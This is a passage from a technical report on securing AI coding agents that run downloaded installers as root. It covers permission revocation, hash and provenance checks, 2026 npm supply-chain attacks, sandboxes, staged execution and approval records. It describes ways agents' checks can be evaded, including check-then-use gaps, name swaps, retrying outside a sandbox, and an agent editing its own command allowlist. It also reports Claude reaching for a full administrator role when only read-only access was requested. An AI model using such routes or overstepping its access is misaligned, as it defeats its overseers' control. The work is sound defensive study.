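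PORTICO bases these decisions on events such as a test that PORTICO itself started or a decision by an authenticated person, not on the model's own account of events. The model cannot gain a permission that the contract lacks by explaining why it wants a file, and it cannot close or extend a permission by claiming to have finished.

To isolate the effect of cancellation, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO blocked every attempt and the comparison system allowed them all. In six scripted cases that used an old handle to write to a file, PORTICO blocked every write and the comparison system carried them all out. Six further cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, had the same results.

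These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that cancels handles should reject cancelled ones. They show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often an agent would misuse leftover authority. The figures on task completion are more informative. In 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents using PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for agents with a fixed list of allowed tools. Agents that had only their initial permissions and could not request more succeeded in 21 per cent of runs.

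In supplementary tests on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while a version that did not cancel permissions succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended permissions too early or offered no trusted way to renew them, and to models that did not request a new permission. The study did not measure how long contracts take to write, though that could determine whether anyone uses such a system for a routine installation.

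None of the reported tests involved installing software as root. PORTICO's standing prohibitions forbid piping a download into a shell, so it would block the vendor's original command. But its design suits the copy step, because a contract could let the agent request one write to `/usr/local/bin/dbtool` and end that permission once the monitor has confirmed that the tool starts under an ordinary account.

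Ending a permission stops only later calls that go through the monitor. Docker cautions that exiting a shell that has access to the Docker service does not remove that access from background processes started in that shell. Similarly, if the vendor's script ran as root and left a service running, that service keeps root's authority after the agent's permission ends.

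## Verification: what a hash, a signature or a build record shows

Some installations need root even after every attempt to avoid it, for instance when the database tool includes a kernel driver. The policy can then require verification, and publishers offer several kinds of evidence for this. Each is used to check the file, or the server that sent it, against another value, and a match is only as trustworthy as the source of that value.

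### Connections, hashes and signatures

The simplest check is the one `curl` makes automatically when it opens an https connection. It confirms that a certificate authority the machine trusts issued the server's certificate for that domain. Nobody between the server and the laptop can then alter the script unnoticed. But the check offers no protection if an attacker has broken into the server or if the agent has the wrong domain. Someone who buys the vendor's lapsed domain can get a valid certificate for it within minutes. The `-L` option in the vendor's line makes `curl` follow redirects, by default even to an unencrypted address. Adding `--proto '=https'` restricts `curl` to https.

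Many vendors publish a hash next to the download, usually made with SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match shows that the agent has the same file as whoever published the hash. However, if `vendor.example` serves both the script and its hash, the hash adds almost no protection against a break-in at that site, because an attacker who can replace the script can usually replace the hash to match. A hash from the vendor's site still catches a damaged download, and it helps if the script came from a mirror, a copy that another organisation hosts.

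A hash is much more useful when it comes from a different place than the download. SLSA, a set of guidelines for supply-chain security, cites the attack on Codecov, whose customers ran its upload script in their build systems. The attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious version of the script where users downloaded it, so the encrypted connection delivered it intact. A customer discovered the change in April 2021 because the script's hash didn't match the one Codecov had published on GitHub.

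A publisher's signature lets an agent check a script without trusting the server it came from. The publisher signs the script with a private key, ideally kept off the web server, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. An attacker who controls only the web server can't sign a changed script, but can replace the public key if the agent gets it from the same page. An old signature also remains valid after the publisher finds a flaw in the script, so an attacker can serve an outdated version unless the policy requires a particular one. A signature can't protect against a dishonest publisher or a stolen private key.

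### Package indexes, build records and reproducible builds

A signed package index lets one signature cover thousands of packages. The operators of a Debian or Ubuntu archive sign a short file that lists the hashes of the index files, which list the hash of every package. The package manager, `apt`, checks the signature with keys already on the machine, then checks the index files against the signed hashes and the downloaded package against the index. A malicious package that gets into the archive would still pass these checks, so safety also depends on the operators and package maintainers being honest.

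`apt` has no signed index entry for a package file downloaded from the vendor's website, so installing the file bypasses the index. Many vendors instead offer their own package repository, and the setup instructions usually begin with adding the vendor's key as root. An agent that follows them gives whoever controls that key a way to run code as root that lasts beyond the one installation.

Unlike these checks, a build record, usually called provenance, connects the file with its source code. A build platform such as GitHub Actions writes and signs a statement that it built a file with a given hash from a specific version of the source code in a specific repository. The in-toto standard defines the format of such statements, and SLSA defines what a build record should contain and how well protected the platform must be. Sigstore, a signing service, issues a short-lived certificate to the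 build job and records the signature in a public log, so maintainers don't need to guard a long-term key.

SLSA has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires a record of the build process, mainly to catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a signed record from a hosted platform, which addresses tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which addresses tampering during the build.

To use a build record, the harness computes the file's hash, finds the record that lists it, checks the signature, and compares the repository and build workflow with the expected ones. The last comparison is essential because an attacker can get a valid record for a file built in their own repository. According to SLSA, a build record would have shown that the file in the Codecov case did not come from the expected repository and build process.

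A check that compares only repository names can accept an attacker's package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw that Bloom Security found in trusted publishing, which lets a chosen GitHub repository publish an npm package without a stored password. npm identified the repository by its name instead of the permanent number GitHub gives it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could often claim the old name and publish new versions of the package with valid build records. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, though nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw. GitHub, which owns npm, has since shipped fixes. A policy that stores an expected repository's name should also store its permanent number.

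SLSA's specification excludes code quality, producers who ship malicious software on purpose, and dependencies, each of which needs its own record. Closed-source software also has no public repository to compare with the record. In the example, the install script is probably plain text that no platform built, so a build record would add little to a signature. A build record would be more useful for the compiled database tool that the script downloads.

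A reproducible build reduces reliance on a single build platform. The project arranges its build so that the same source and tools always produce identical bytes, and independent parties repeat the build and compare hashes. An attacker would then have to compromise all of them, or a tool they share. But if malicious code is already in the source, every honest rebuild will reproduce it. An agent could rebuild the software itself, though this would take much longer than comparing a hash and would run the project's build code, which is also downloaded.

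### What the owner has to supply

Each check depends on a value that the agent cannot derive from the download, such as a key or an expected hash. An agent working alone can run the computation, but it will probably look for that value on the vendor's page.

| Evidence | What the agent can do unaided | What the owner must fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Require https, including after redirects | The vendor's correct domain |
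| Published hash | Compute the script's hash | The expected hash, from a separate source |
| Publisher's signature | Run the signature check | The vendor's public key and the acceptable versions |
| Signed package index | Install a package by name | The permitted repositories and their keys |
| Build record | Find the record and check its signature | The expected repository, workflow and build platform |
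| Reproducible build | Rebuild the tool, or look up others' results | The source version and the rebuilders to rely on |

The owner should keep these values where the agent's account can't change them, and the harness should do the comparison. Otherwise, an attacker who replaces the script could also post a new hash on the vendor's page, and a helpful agent might update the stored one to match. A legitimate new release changes the hash too, so the policy needs a rule for mismatches. The safest rule is to stop until the owner has looked at the new version. If the vendor has a separate address for each version, the agent can keep using the old version in the meantime.

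A lock file lists the exact version and expected hash of every package a project uses, including those that other packages bring in. On npm, `npm ci` installs only what the lock file lists, whereas `npm install` may change the file. pip can likewise refuse any package without a listed hash. Some automation of this kind is unavoidable, because few owners could check every package by hand. Help Net Security reports an estimate by Bloom, which sells security software, that agents install close to 350 packages a month on developer machines, not counting dependencies.

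A lock file only preserves an earlier choice, though. If an agent creates or updates one while a malicious release is current, the file will make every later installation fetch the same malware. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends automatic checks that flag unexpected changes to lock files. If a project's agents install software as root, those changes should require the owner's approval.

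### Malicious releases with valid build records

In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malware through legitimate publishers' accounts and build systems. On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, one attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026), at least one of these packages has more than 12 million downloads a week.

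The attacker got code into TanStack's automated build and took a short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory, rather than stealing a stored npm password or token. The malicious packages therefore had valid build records at SLSA level 3, the highest level. That level covers how well the build platform is protected, but it doesn't ensure that a project's own build steps are clean.

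The malware stole credentials from machines that installed the packages and used those credentials to infect other publishers' packages. It could also add itself to Claude Code's settings so that it ran every time Claude Code launched (The Hacker News, *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages*, 2026). Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies hit, according to its *post incident review for tanstack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

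The second attack began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library. They added malicious files to the project's main branch and made a release, which GitHub Actions built and signed as usual. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* counts more than 430 compromised packages. The two billion figure is how often those packages are normally installed each month, not the number of machines that ran the malware.

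A reproducible build would probably have helped in only one of these cases. The TanStack attacker inserted the malicious file during the build, so an independent rebuild from the project's own source should have produced different bytes. In the keyv attack, the malicious code was in the source, so a rebuild would have matched.

The other checks would have passed in both cases, because the packages came from the right registry, under the right names, with valid records from the right repositories. After a similar attack in September, the security firm CloudSEK wrote that "provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

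Verification shows where code came from, but not whether it is harmless. It still stops many attackers, including anyone who controls only a mirror, a lookalike website or a newly registered package name. An attacker then has to compromise the publisher, which is usually harder but evidently happens. A policy for running scripts as root has to account for that possibility.

### Package age, allowlists, scans and reading the script

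Owners can add checks that bear more directly on whether the code is malicious, and the easiest is a minimum package age. OWASP recommends treating packages less than 30 days old with suspicion and automatically blocking those below a set age. This works well against newly registered names, including names that models invented. But keyv was an old package with a new malicious version, so the minimum should apply to each version's age.

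Even a short delay before installing a new release can help a lot. OpenNET's Russian report *В 42 NPM-пакета TanStack интегрирован самораспространяющийся червь* states that the malicious TanStack versions were noticed after 20 minutes and blocked after an hour and a half. The malicious LiteLLM releases in March were available for 46 minutes. A one-day delay would have kept an agent from installing any of them, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless the owner makes an exception.

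The delay works only if someone else discovers the malware in that time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes the September attack, in which the malicious code ran when a user started the program, not during installation. A scanner that only installed the package would not have triggered it. The release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes, but no public advisory had appeared by the time CloudSEK published its report 11 days later. A project that had pinned the version in its lock file would have had no warning.

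The vendor's install script doesn't have a reliable age. A registry records when it received each version, but a file from the vendor's website has only the date that the vendor's server supplies. To establish the script's age, the owner would have to record when a particular hash first appeared.

An allowlist limits the agent to packages the owner has approved. A list of names only would have let in the malicious versions of keyv and TanStack, because organisations tend to approve popular libraries. Adding the version and hash fixes this, but the list is then a lock file that someone has to maintain. A list of names still stops an agent from installing a package whose name it made up.

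Malware scans examine the code itself. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the company's automated package monitor alerted its staff to the keyv attack. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary, argues that scanners had almost nothing to find on disk because the malware ran in memory. That seems overstated, since Elastic Security Labs found a 711-kilobyte obfuscated file in the packages. A scan could have examined that file before installation, but a scan afterwards would have been too late because the code ran before the installation finished.

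One successful alert doesn't establish a monitor's detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of the malicious packages it missed. The scanner rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenClaw can't be used instead, because they concern accidental flaws rather than deliberately hidden malware. Without a measured rate, a clean scan is weak grounds for running code as root.

It is also worth having the agent read the script, which may show which files it downloads, which steps need root and whether a simpler installation is possible. But reading the script has serious weaknesses as a safety check, because the script may contain text that manipulates the agent, the harmful part may be in a file that the script downloads later, and an attacker can hide a small change in a large file. The malicious loader in the September attack was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file.

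A policy can limit the damage from a wrong judgment by having the harness stop the run if the agent finds something suspicious in the script, but still apply every other condition if it finds nothing. A separate model with no tools could do the reading, so that hostile text in the script would never reach the agent that can run commands.

### Running the same bytes that passed the check

A check applies only to the bytes examined. If the agent verifies a saved script but then runs the vendor's original command, `curl` downloads the script again, and the new copy may differ. Running the saved copy avoids that, but another process could still replace that copy after the check, as it could a freshly built tool. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

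With agents, the gap between checking something and using it can last as long as the model takes to choose its next step. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied such gaps between agents' tool calls in *Mind the Gap*. They used a language model to identify pairs of tools where one checks something and the other then uses it, and replaced each pair with a single tool that does both. They also rewrote prompts to make the agents less likely to plan such sequences.

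*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the combined defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent on a benchmark of 66 tasks. That leaves two-thirds of the flaws, far too many for code that runs as root. The combined tool is still worth using, but the harness should make it the only way to run a downloaded installer.

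On Linux, the owner can adapt the root-owned helper program that protects the copying of a built tool. The agent saves the script under its ordinary account, without running it, and passes the file to the program. A simple version looks like this:

```
#!/bin/bash
set -e
dir=$(mktemp -d /root/stage.XXXXXX)
install -m 0500 -- "$1" "$dir/install.sh"
cd "$dir"
sha256sum -c /etc/agent/dbtool.sha256
exec bash ./install.sh
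```

It works in this order:

1. Create a new directory that only root can enter.
2. Copy the script into it and make the copy read-only.
3. Compute the hash of the copy and compare it with the value the owner stored under `/etc`.
4. Stop if the hashes differ. Otherwise, run that same copy.

The program has to copy the agent's file before hashing the copy. Otherwise, another process could change the file between hashing and copying. Once the copy is made, the agent's account can change the original without affecting it. The copy also has to stay unchanged until the script finishes, because `bash` reads a script piece by piece as it runs. The directory's permissions prevent ordinary accounts from changing the copy. The read-only setting mainly guards against accidents, since root can override it.

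As before, the `sudo` rules should allow only this program, or the agent could skip the check with `sudo bash`.

The hash covers the script but not any files it downloads, such as the latest version of the database tool. The owner should check whether the script includes hashes for everything it fetches. If it doesn't, it may be better to pin the hash of the tool's own file and install that without the script.

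### Names Are Not Objects

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) extends the same principle to all of an agent's actions. Commey argues that many exploits against coding agents happen because a check approves a name and a later step uses that name for something else. The name may be a file path that now leads to another file, or a familiar command whose options change what it does. The remedy is to identify the actual object before deciding whether to approve it, and then to use only that object.

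Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell, where it can't directly start programs, use the network or read the contents of its project's files. To do any of these, it has to send a signed request to a broker outside the cell. Before carrying out the request, the broker confirms who sent it, works out which object it refers to, applies the policy to that object, and holds the request for a human reviewer if the policy requires one. The broker also keeps a signed log.

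The broker records each file's inode number, which the file system uses to identify the file regardless of its name. When it later opens the file for reading, it refuses to follow links and checks that the number has not changed. Programs that the broker starts run in another sandbox, with rules generated from the same policy.

Approvals follow the same principle. The reviewer sees the object the broker identified, not just the name the agent supplied. The broker ties the approval to the cell, the exact request and that object, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless file and then use it for another. The approval expires after ten minutes and works only once.

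Commey tested a macOS prototype with 74 scripted attacks, including recreations of ten publicly disclosed incidents. In separate tests, Commey measured how much ordinary work each setup allowed, using 46 single operations and seven longer workflows on a small Python project.

| Setup | Successful attacks, of 74 | Operations completed, of 46 | Workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 46 | 7 |
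| Tool allowlist | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held another 14 for review, whose outcome would depend on the reviewer. The two successful attacks sent a disguised secret to a destination that the policy allowed. They reflect a limit of the policy, not a mix-up between names and objects. The 43 completed operations required eight approvals.

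Some of the tests isolated the value of binding a check to an object. When Commey stopped tying approvals to objects but still required the request to match exactly, two more attacks succeeded. In another test, a process replaced a folder with a link after the folder was checked but before it was used. The replacement worked in all ten trials with two of ZTAC's defences switched off, and in none when either was on.

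The comparison probably favours ZTAC, because Commey designed both the system and the attacks. The command sandbox used in the comparison also only approximates those in commercial agents. The eight flaws that Commey found in ZTAC during development may be the most convincing evidence that the problem is hard, since seven of them were themselves cases of confusing a name with an object. In one, the broker tied an approval only to the wording of the request, so the agent could point the name to a different file after the reviewer had agreed.

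In its present form, ZTAC could not run the vendor's installer, because it doesn't let the programs it starts launch other programs or use the network, and most install scripts do both. Its file check would also need a hash to verify an installer, because a file keeps its inode number when someone rewrites it in place. Commey notes that ZTAC identifies programs by their path, not by the opened file. An installer that runs as root would therefore have to be stored where the agent cannot write.

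## Sandboxing: what isolation can hold when the code runs as root

The malicious TanStack and keyv releases came from the right repositories with valid build records, so a policy may also require the harness to run downloaded code in a sandbox, which limits what code can do regardless of its source. How well it contains an installer running as root depends mainly on what the sandbox shares with the host, the machine it runs on.

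### What each layer shares with the host

The lightest sandboxes restrict an ordinary process. On Linux, Landlock lets a process give up access to files and network ports, and seccomp filters its system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A process can't undo either restriction, and everything it starts inherits both. Bubblewrap, also on Linux, starts a command with some directories missing or read-only. On macOS, Seatbelt restricts a process to the operations its profile permits. With all of these, the code still runs on the host's kernel and mostly sees the host's own files.

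A container gives the code its own file system, process list and network settings. An installer can replace every program in the container without touching the host's copies. But the installer's system calls go to the host's kernel, which has to keep the container and the host apart.

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host's kernel. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the code's system calls itself and makes far fewer calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in the host's kernel is harder to reach. According to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), build tools run more slowly under gVisor and sometimes hit compatibility problems. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own and relies on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to keep it apart from the host.

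| Layer | What the code has to itself | What stands between root inside and the host |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | A narrowed view of the host's files | The host's kernel |
| Container | Files, process list, network settings | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | The same, plus a kernel that runs as a program | gVisor, then the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | The hypervisor |

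According to Willison, Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai, Seatbelt or bubblewrap for Claude Code on a user's own machine, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork.

A virtual machine is the sensible default for an unknown installer that needs root. Root normally controls the kernel, but a virtual machine has its own kernel, so the installer can control that one without controlling the host's.

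### Root inside, ordinary user outside

Linux can also make code root within a limited area. It does this with a user namespace, which has its own table of user numbers. If the developer's account is number 1000, the table might look like this:

```
inside    outside    count
     0       1000        1
     1     100000    65536
```

The first row maps root inside the namespace to the developer's account outside it. The second maps other accounts to a block of user IDs that the machine's owner has reserved for the developer in `/etc/subuid`. Package managers need these extra accounts because many packages create an account for a service and give it ownership of some files.

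An installer running as root in a user namespace sees its user ID as 0, so its check for root passes. It has root's capabilities only over things that belong to the namespace. It can mount a file system in its own view, but it can't load a kernel module or set the clock, because those changes would affect the whole machine. When it opens a host file, the kernel applies the permissions of the developer's account outside the namespace, so it can't read the system's password hashes, but it can read the developer's SSH keys unless the sandbox leaves them out.

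Docker's default setup doesn't use user namespaces, so root in a container also has user ID 0 on the host. Docker removes many of root's capabilities and filters system calls, which makes this root much weaker than root on the host. But if the container shares a host directory, the code can change root-owned files in it. If a flaw lets the code escape the container, it runs on the host as root, whereas code escaping from a user namespace would run as the developer or an unused account. Docker's rootless mode avoids this, as does Podman, a similar program, when an ordinary user starts it.

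The harness can read `/proc/self/uid_map` inside a container to check whether root there is also root outside. A row that maps 0 to 0 normally means it is. The harness should also refuse Docker's `--privileged` option, which removes most of the remaining limits.

### What the sandbox has to withhold

A strong layer is little use if the owner connects too much of the host to it. Before root inside a sandbox is tolerable, the sandbox has to keep the following out of reach:

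- Host files: the sandbox should contain the installer and an empty folder for its output, not the developer's home directory.
- Credentials: these include SSH keys, cloud tokens and passwords for publishing packages. On a cloud server, they also include the provider's metadata address, where programs can often fetch keys for the server's role.
- Open network access: code that can contact any server can send out whatever it finds and download more code.
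- Control sockets: these are files through which programs send commands to a service outside, such as the Docker service.
- Places that trusted programs use later: these include shell startup files, directories of commands, Git hooks and the agent's own settings. Code that can write there can wait for a program outside the sandbox to run it.

The network filter must be outside the sandbox, because root in a virtual machine can switch off a firewall that runs in the same machine. The safest approach is for the harness to download and verify everything first, then run the installer with no network access. That fails if the install script fetches the database tool itself, in which case the owner has to permit particular hosts. Wang and Zheng point out that data can leak even through a permitted host if anyone can upload to it.

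The output folder needs care too. Once the developer copies the finished tool out and runs it normally, the sandbox no longer limits it.

### Sandlock

Agents run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a new container for each would slow them noticeably. Wang and Zheng published Sandlock in May 2026 as a lighter option for Linux. It confines a single command and needs neither root nor a system image. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which releases the program as open source.

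Sandlock's threat model covers hostile code in the sandbox and harmless code that processes hostile data. It assumes that the kernel, the agent's harness and Sandlock's supervisor (a process outside the sandbox) are trustworthy. It excludes kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing), local attackers who already have privileges, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources.

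Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where it has enough information to decide. Landlock and seccomp handle rules that are fixed in advance, such as which directories a command may write to. Other decisions depend on what the program does, such as which address it connects to. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address from the program's memory, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the program can't swap the address after the check. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule without allowing this kind of swap, it denies the operation.

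The harness can also have the supervisor report the arguments of each program that starts. Wang and Zheng treat these reports only as a warning sign, because a hostile program can rename `curl` or do the same job with its own code.

Each step can have its own limits. For the vendor's tool, a download step could have network access but be unable to read the developer's files, and a build step could have the source code but no network access. These limits don't apply to the data that one step passes to the next, so a malicious download would still reach the build.

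On a workstation with a six-core processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run it. The database server Redis ran at normal speed in Sandlock, within measurement noise, and at about 76 per cent of normal speed in Docker. Checking network messages individually slowed them more, with a small message and its reply taking 55 microseconds instead of 20, but this delay is negligible next to the time taken by a typical call to a language model.

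Wang and Zheng also tested the rules with ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories or contacting an unlisted host. All ten had the outcome the policy required. The checks were simple violations, not attempts to defeat the sandbox, so they are weak evidence of how well it would withstand a skilled attacker. Sandlock also needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't run with weaker rules on older kernels.

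Sandlock suits the installation in the developer's home directory, but it can't run the vendor's original command. An ordinary process has to set `no_new_privs` before it can use Landlock or seccomp, so `sudo` fails inside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, for hostile workloads on a machine that several customers share. They report that one such system, Firecracker, starts in about 100 milliseconds. That delay would add up over hundreds of commands, but it hardly matters for an occasional installation as root.

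### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default. When the user turns it on, commands run under bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. They can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. By default they can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, so the user has to list the files to hide.

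Sandboxed commands have no direct network connection. They go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each host name against a list of permitted hosts that starts empty. The proxy normally doesn't decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to disguise a connection to an unlisted host as one to a permitted host. With the right settings, the proxy can also keep tokens out of the sandbox. A command then receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to hosts the user has chosen.

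Even in directories where commands can write, some files stay protected, including Claude Code's settings and skills, shell startup files and Git hooks. This protection would block the kind of attack that worked on Amp, in which the agent edited its own list of permitted commands.

On Linux, the vendor's line would fail in this sandbox because bubblewrap sets `no_new_privs` and `/usr/local/bin` is not writable. Claude may then retry the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the developer or a second model reviews the retry, or it runs without review. An existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry. For an installation that needs root, the sandbox mostly moves the decision to whoever approves the retry.

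An owner who relies on this sandbox should change two settings. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents retries outside the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, whereas by default it runs commands without one. The owner should also check the list of excluded commands, which run outside the sandbox even with both settings in place.

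The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). To put these behind the same boundary, Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its separate sandbox program.

### Flaws in the kernel and the proxy

Restricted processes and containers depend on the host's kernel, and several kernel flaws in 2026 let ordinary users become root. The best known, Copy Fail, became public on 29 April. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) traces it to a kernel module for encryption and lists every Ubuntu release before 26.04 as affected. The flaw might also help code escape from a container, though nobody had published a working example at the time.

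Installing updates promptly would not have been enough at first. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, reports in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that an exploit was public before any distribution had released a fixed kernel package. The kernel's developers had added the fix to their own code four weeks earlier. Ubuntu first disabled the faulty module and later released fixed kernels, which take effect only after a restart. A harness can compare the running kernel with the distribution's list of fixed versions and refuse to use a container if the kernel is older than the fixed version.

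Several flaws besides Copy Fail, including one known as Fragnesia, could let a local attacker gain privileges or possibly escape a container, according to an Ubuntu notice that the security company Mondoo reproduces.

User namespaces can add to the risk, because they let ordinary users reach parts of the kernel that otherwise only root can use. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-71066* (2026) describes a networking flaw that attackers can trigger only if they can create user and network namespaces. Ubuntu has restricted this ability by default since version 24.04, which also stops bubblewrap from working. To let the sandbox create its namespaces, Anthropic's setup guide has the owner add an exception for bubblewrap alone. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the exception doesn't cover commands that run inside the sandbox, including downloaded code.

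In a virtual machine, a flaw like Copy Fail would give an installer root over the virtual machine's own kernel, which an installer running as root already has. To reach the host, an attacker would usually need a flaw in the hypervisor or in something the owner had connected to the virtual machine. Hypervisors have such flaws, so a virtual machine is a stronger but imperfect barrier.

The permitted way out of a sandbox can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation in which the agents' only permitted network route was a package proxy, and the proxy was flawed. A proxy that handles requests from hostile code needs to be updated as promptly as the kernel, and it should hold only the credentials it requires.

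### Staged execution with try

Some software can stay in its sandbox permanently. For example, the developer could keep the database tool in a container and use it there. But a driver has to run in the host's kernel, and a system package has to change the host's directories. For these, a sandbox can only be used to test the change. The harness runs the installer on a copy, someone inspects the effects, and the owner commits or discards them.

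Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, built a Linux command, `try`, that does this for file changes. The user puts it in front of the program to rehearse:

`curl -fsSL vendor.example/install.sh | try bash`

`try` uses OverlayFS, a Linux file system that places an empty writable layer over the real directories, so it doesn't need to copy the disk. When the script reads a file it hasn't changed, it gets the real one. When it changes a file, OverlayFS stores the new version in the writable layer, and when it deletes one, OverlayFS puts a marker there. The script sees its changes as if they had happened, but the host's files stay as they were.

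When the script finishes, the upper layer holds all its file changes, and `try` lists them. The user can keep all of them, some or none. To commit, `try` moves the new files into place and deletes the files that have markers.

Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 tasks. After a commit, the file system was identical to the result of running the same command directly. Most of the overhead is fixed setup time, so a trivial command took 165 milliseconds, while sorting a file of 10 million lines took about 1.1 times as long as normal.

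The changes can be hard to inspect. A large installer may change thousands of files, and a list of paths doesn't show whether a new program is malicious. Keeping only some of the changes can also break the software. Lamprou and colleagues offer an add-on that uses a language model to summarise the list, but an attacker could choose file names that influence the summary.

`try` is also a poor choice for code that may be hostile. Its designers built it to catch mistakes, not to stop malicious programs that try to get around it. An earlier version of the project's introduction, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns against using it for commands the user doesn't trust. By default, the script can read the developer's files and use the network, so it could send out an SSH key before the developer sees any list of changes. The developer can set options to hide chosen paths and turn off the network.

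Turning the network off matters in any rehearsal, because discarding file changes doesn't bring back data that has already left. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which applies staged execution to coding agents, blocks outbound connections for this reason. It still records each attempted connection, the process that made it, and the files that process had read. *Tether* (2026) builds on `try` and holds back each command's effects until a policy accepts them.

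### Rehearsing an installation that needs root

The vendor's installer would probably fail under `try`, where the script is root only inside a user namespace that maps a single account, the developer's. Lamprou and colleagues note that such a process can't switch to another user or work on files that other users own, and `/usr/local/bin` belongs to root. Running `try` with `sudo` would be a mistake, because `try` maps the account that starts it to root inside the namespace, and that account would then be the host's root.

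A virtual machine is better for this. The owner prepares one with the host's operating system and kernel version but none of the developer's data, and the rehearsal goes as follows:

1. The harness saves a snapshot of the virtual machine, copies in the verified installer and its files, and blocks the network.
2. The installer runs as root.
3. The harness shuts the virtual machine down and compares its disk with the snapshot from outside, looking for new programs, accounts, services and scheduled jobs.
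4. If the owner accepts the changes, the root-owned helper program copies the chosen files to the host. Otherwise, the harness restores the snapshot.

The comparison has to happen outside the sandbox because the installer, running as root, could have altered the tools inside. Copying the inspected files to the host is also safer than running the installer again there, since it might behave differently. Some steps, such as loading the driver or starting a service, can't be done by copying files, so the owner has to do them with the host's own commands.

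A trial run in a virtual machine that shows no problems is only moderate evidence that the software is safe. Malicious code can look for signs of a virtual machine, wait until a later date or, as in the September attack on npm, run only when a user starts the program. Drivers are harder to test because the virtual machine usually lacks the hardware they control, so much of their code may never run. Once the owner loads a driver on the host, it runs with the kernel's full authority and outside any sandbox.

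## Approval by a person or by a model

Someone has to decide whether to load a driver like that. The approver judges whether the action serves what the user asked for, which neither verification nor sandboxing can determine. A tool the user never wanted can still have a matching hash and run smoothly in a sandbox test.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a case within the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The role was real and would have worked, but a reviewing model stopped the command because the request was for much less access.

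Most approvers can judge little more than the purpose of running a script, because the prompt doesn't show what is in it. Approval therefore works best after the other checks have given the approver evidence to review, such as a matching hash or the list of files from a trial run.

### What an approval has to specify

"Yes, install it" leaves open which file may run, with what rights and how often. Like the approvals in Commey's ZTAC, an approval for an installer should cover one exact command and file, here identified by its hash, and expire after a single use or at a set time. It should also name the account and the machine, since permission to run one installer as root is not permission to use `sudo` for the rest of the afternoon. For the vendor's installer, the record might look like this:

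```
purpose      install dbtool for all accounts on this laptop
file         install.sh, sha256 <hash of the saved copy>
command      bash ./install.sh
runs as      root
valid for    one run, until 15:10
approved by  the developer
```

Models, like people, can misjudge what a vague approval covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that in a test, the company's reviewing model let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

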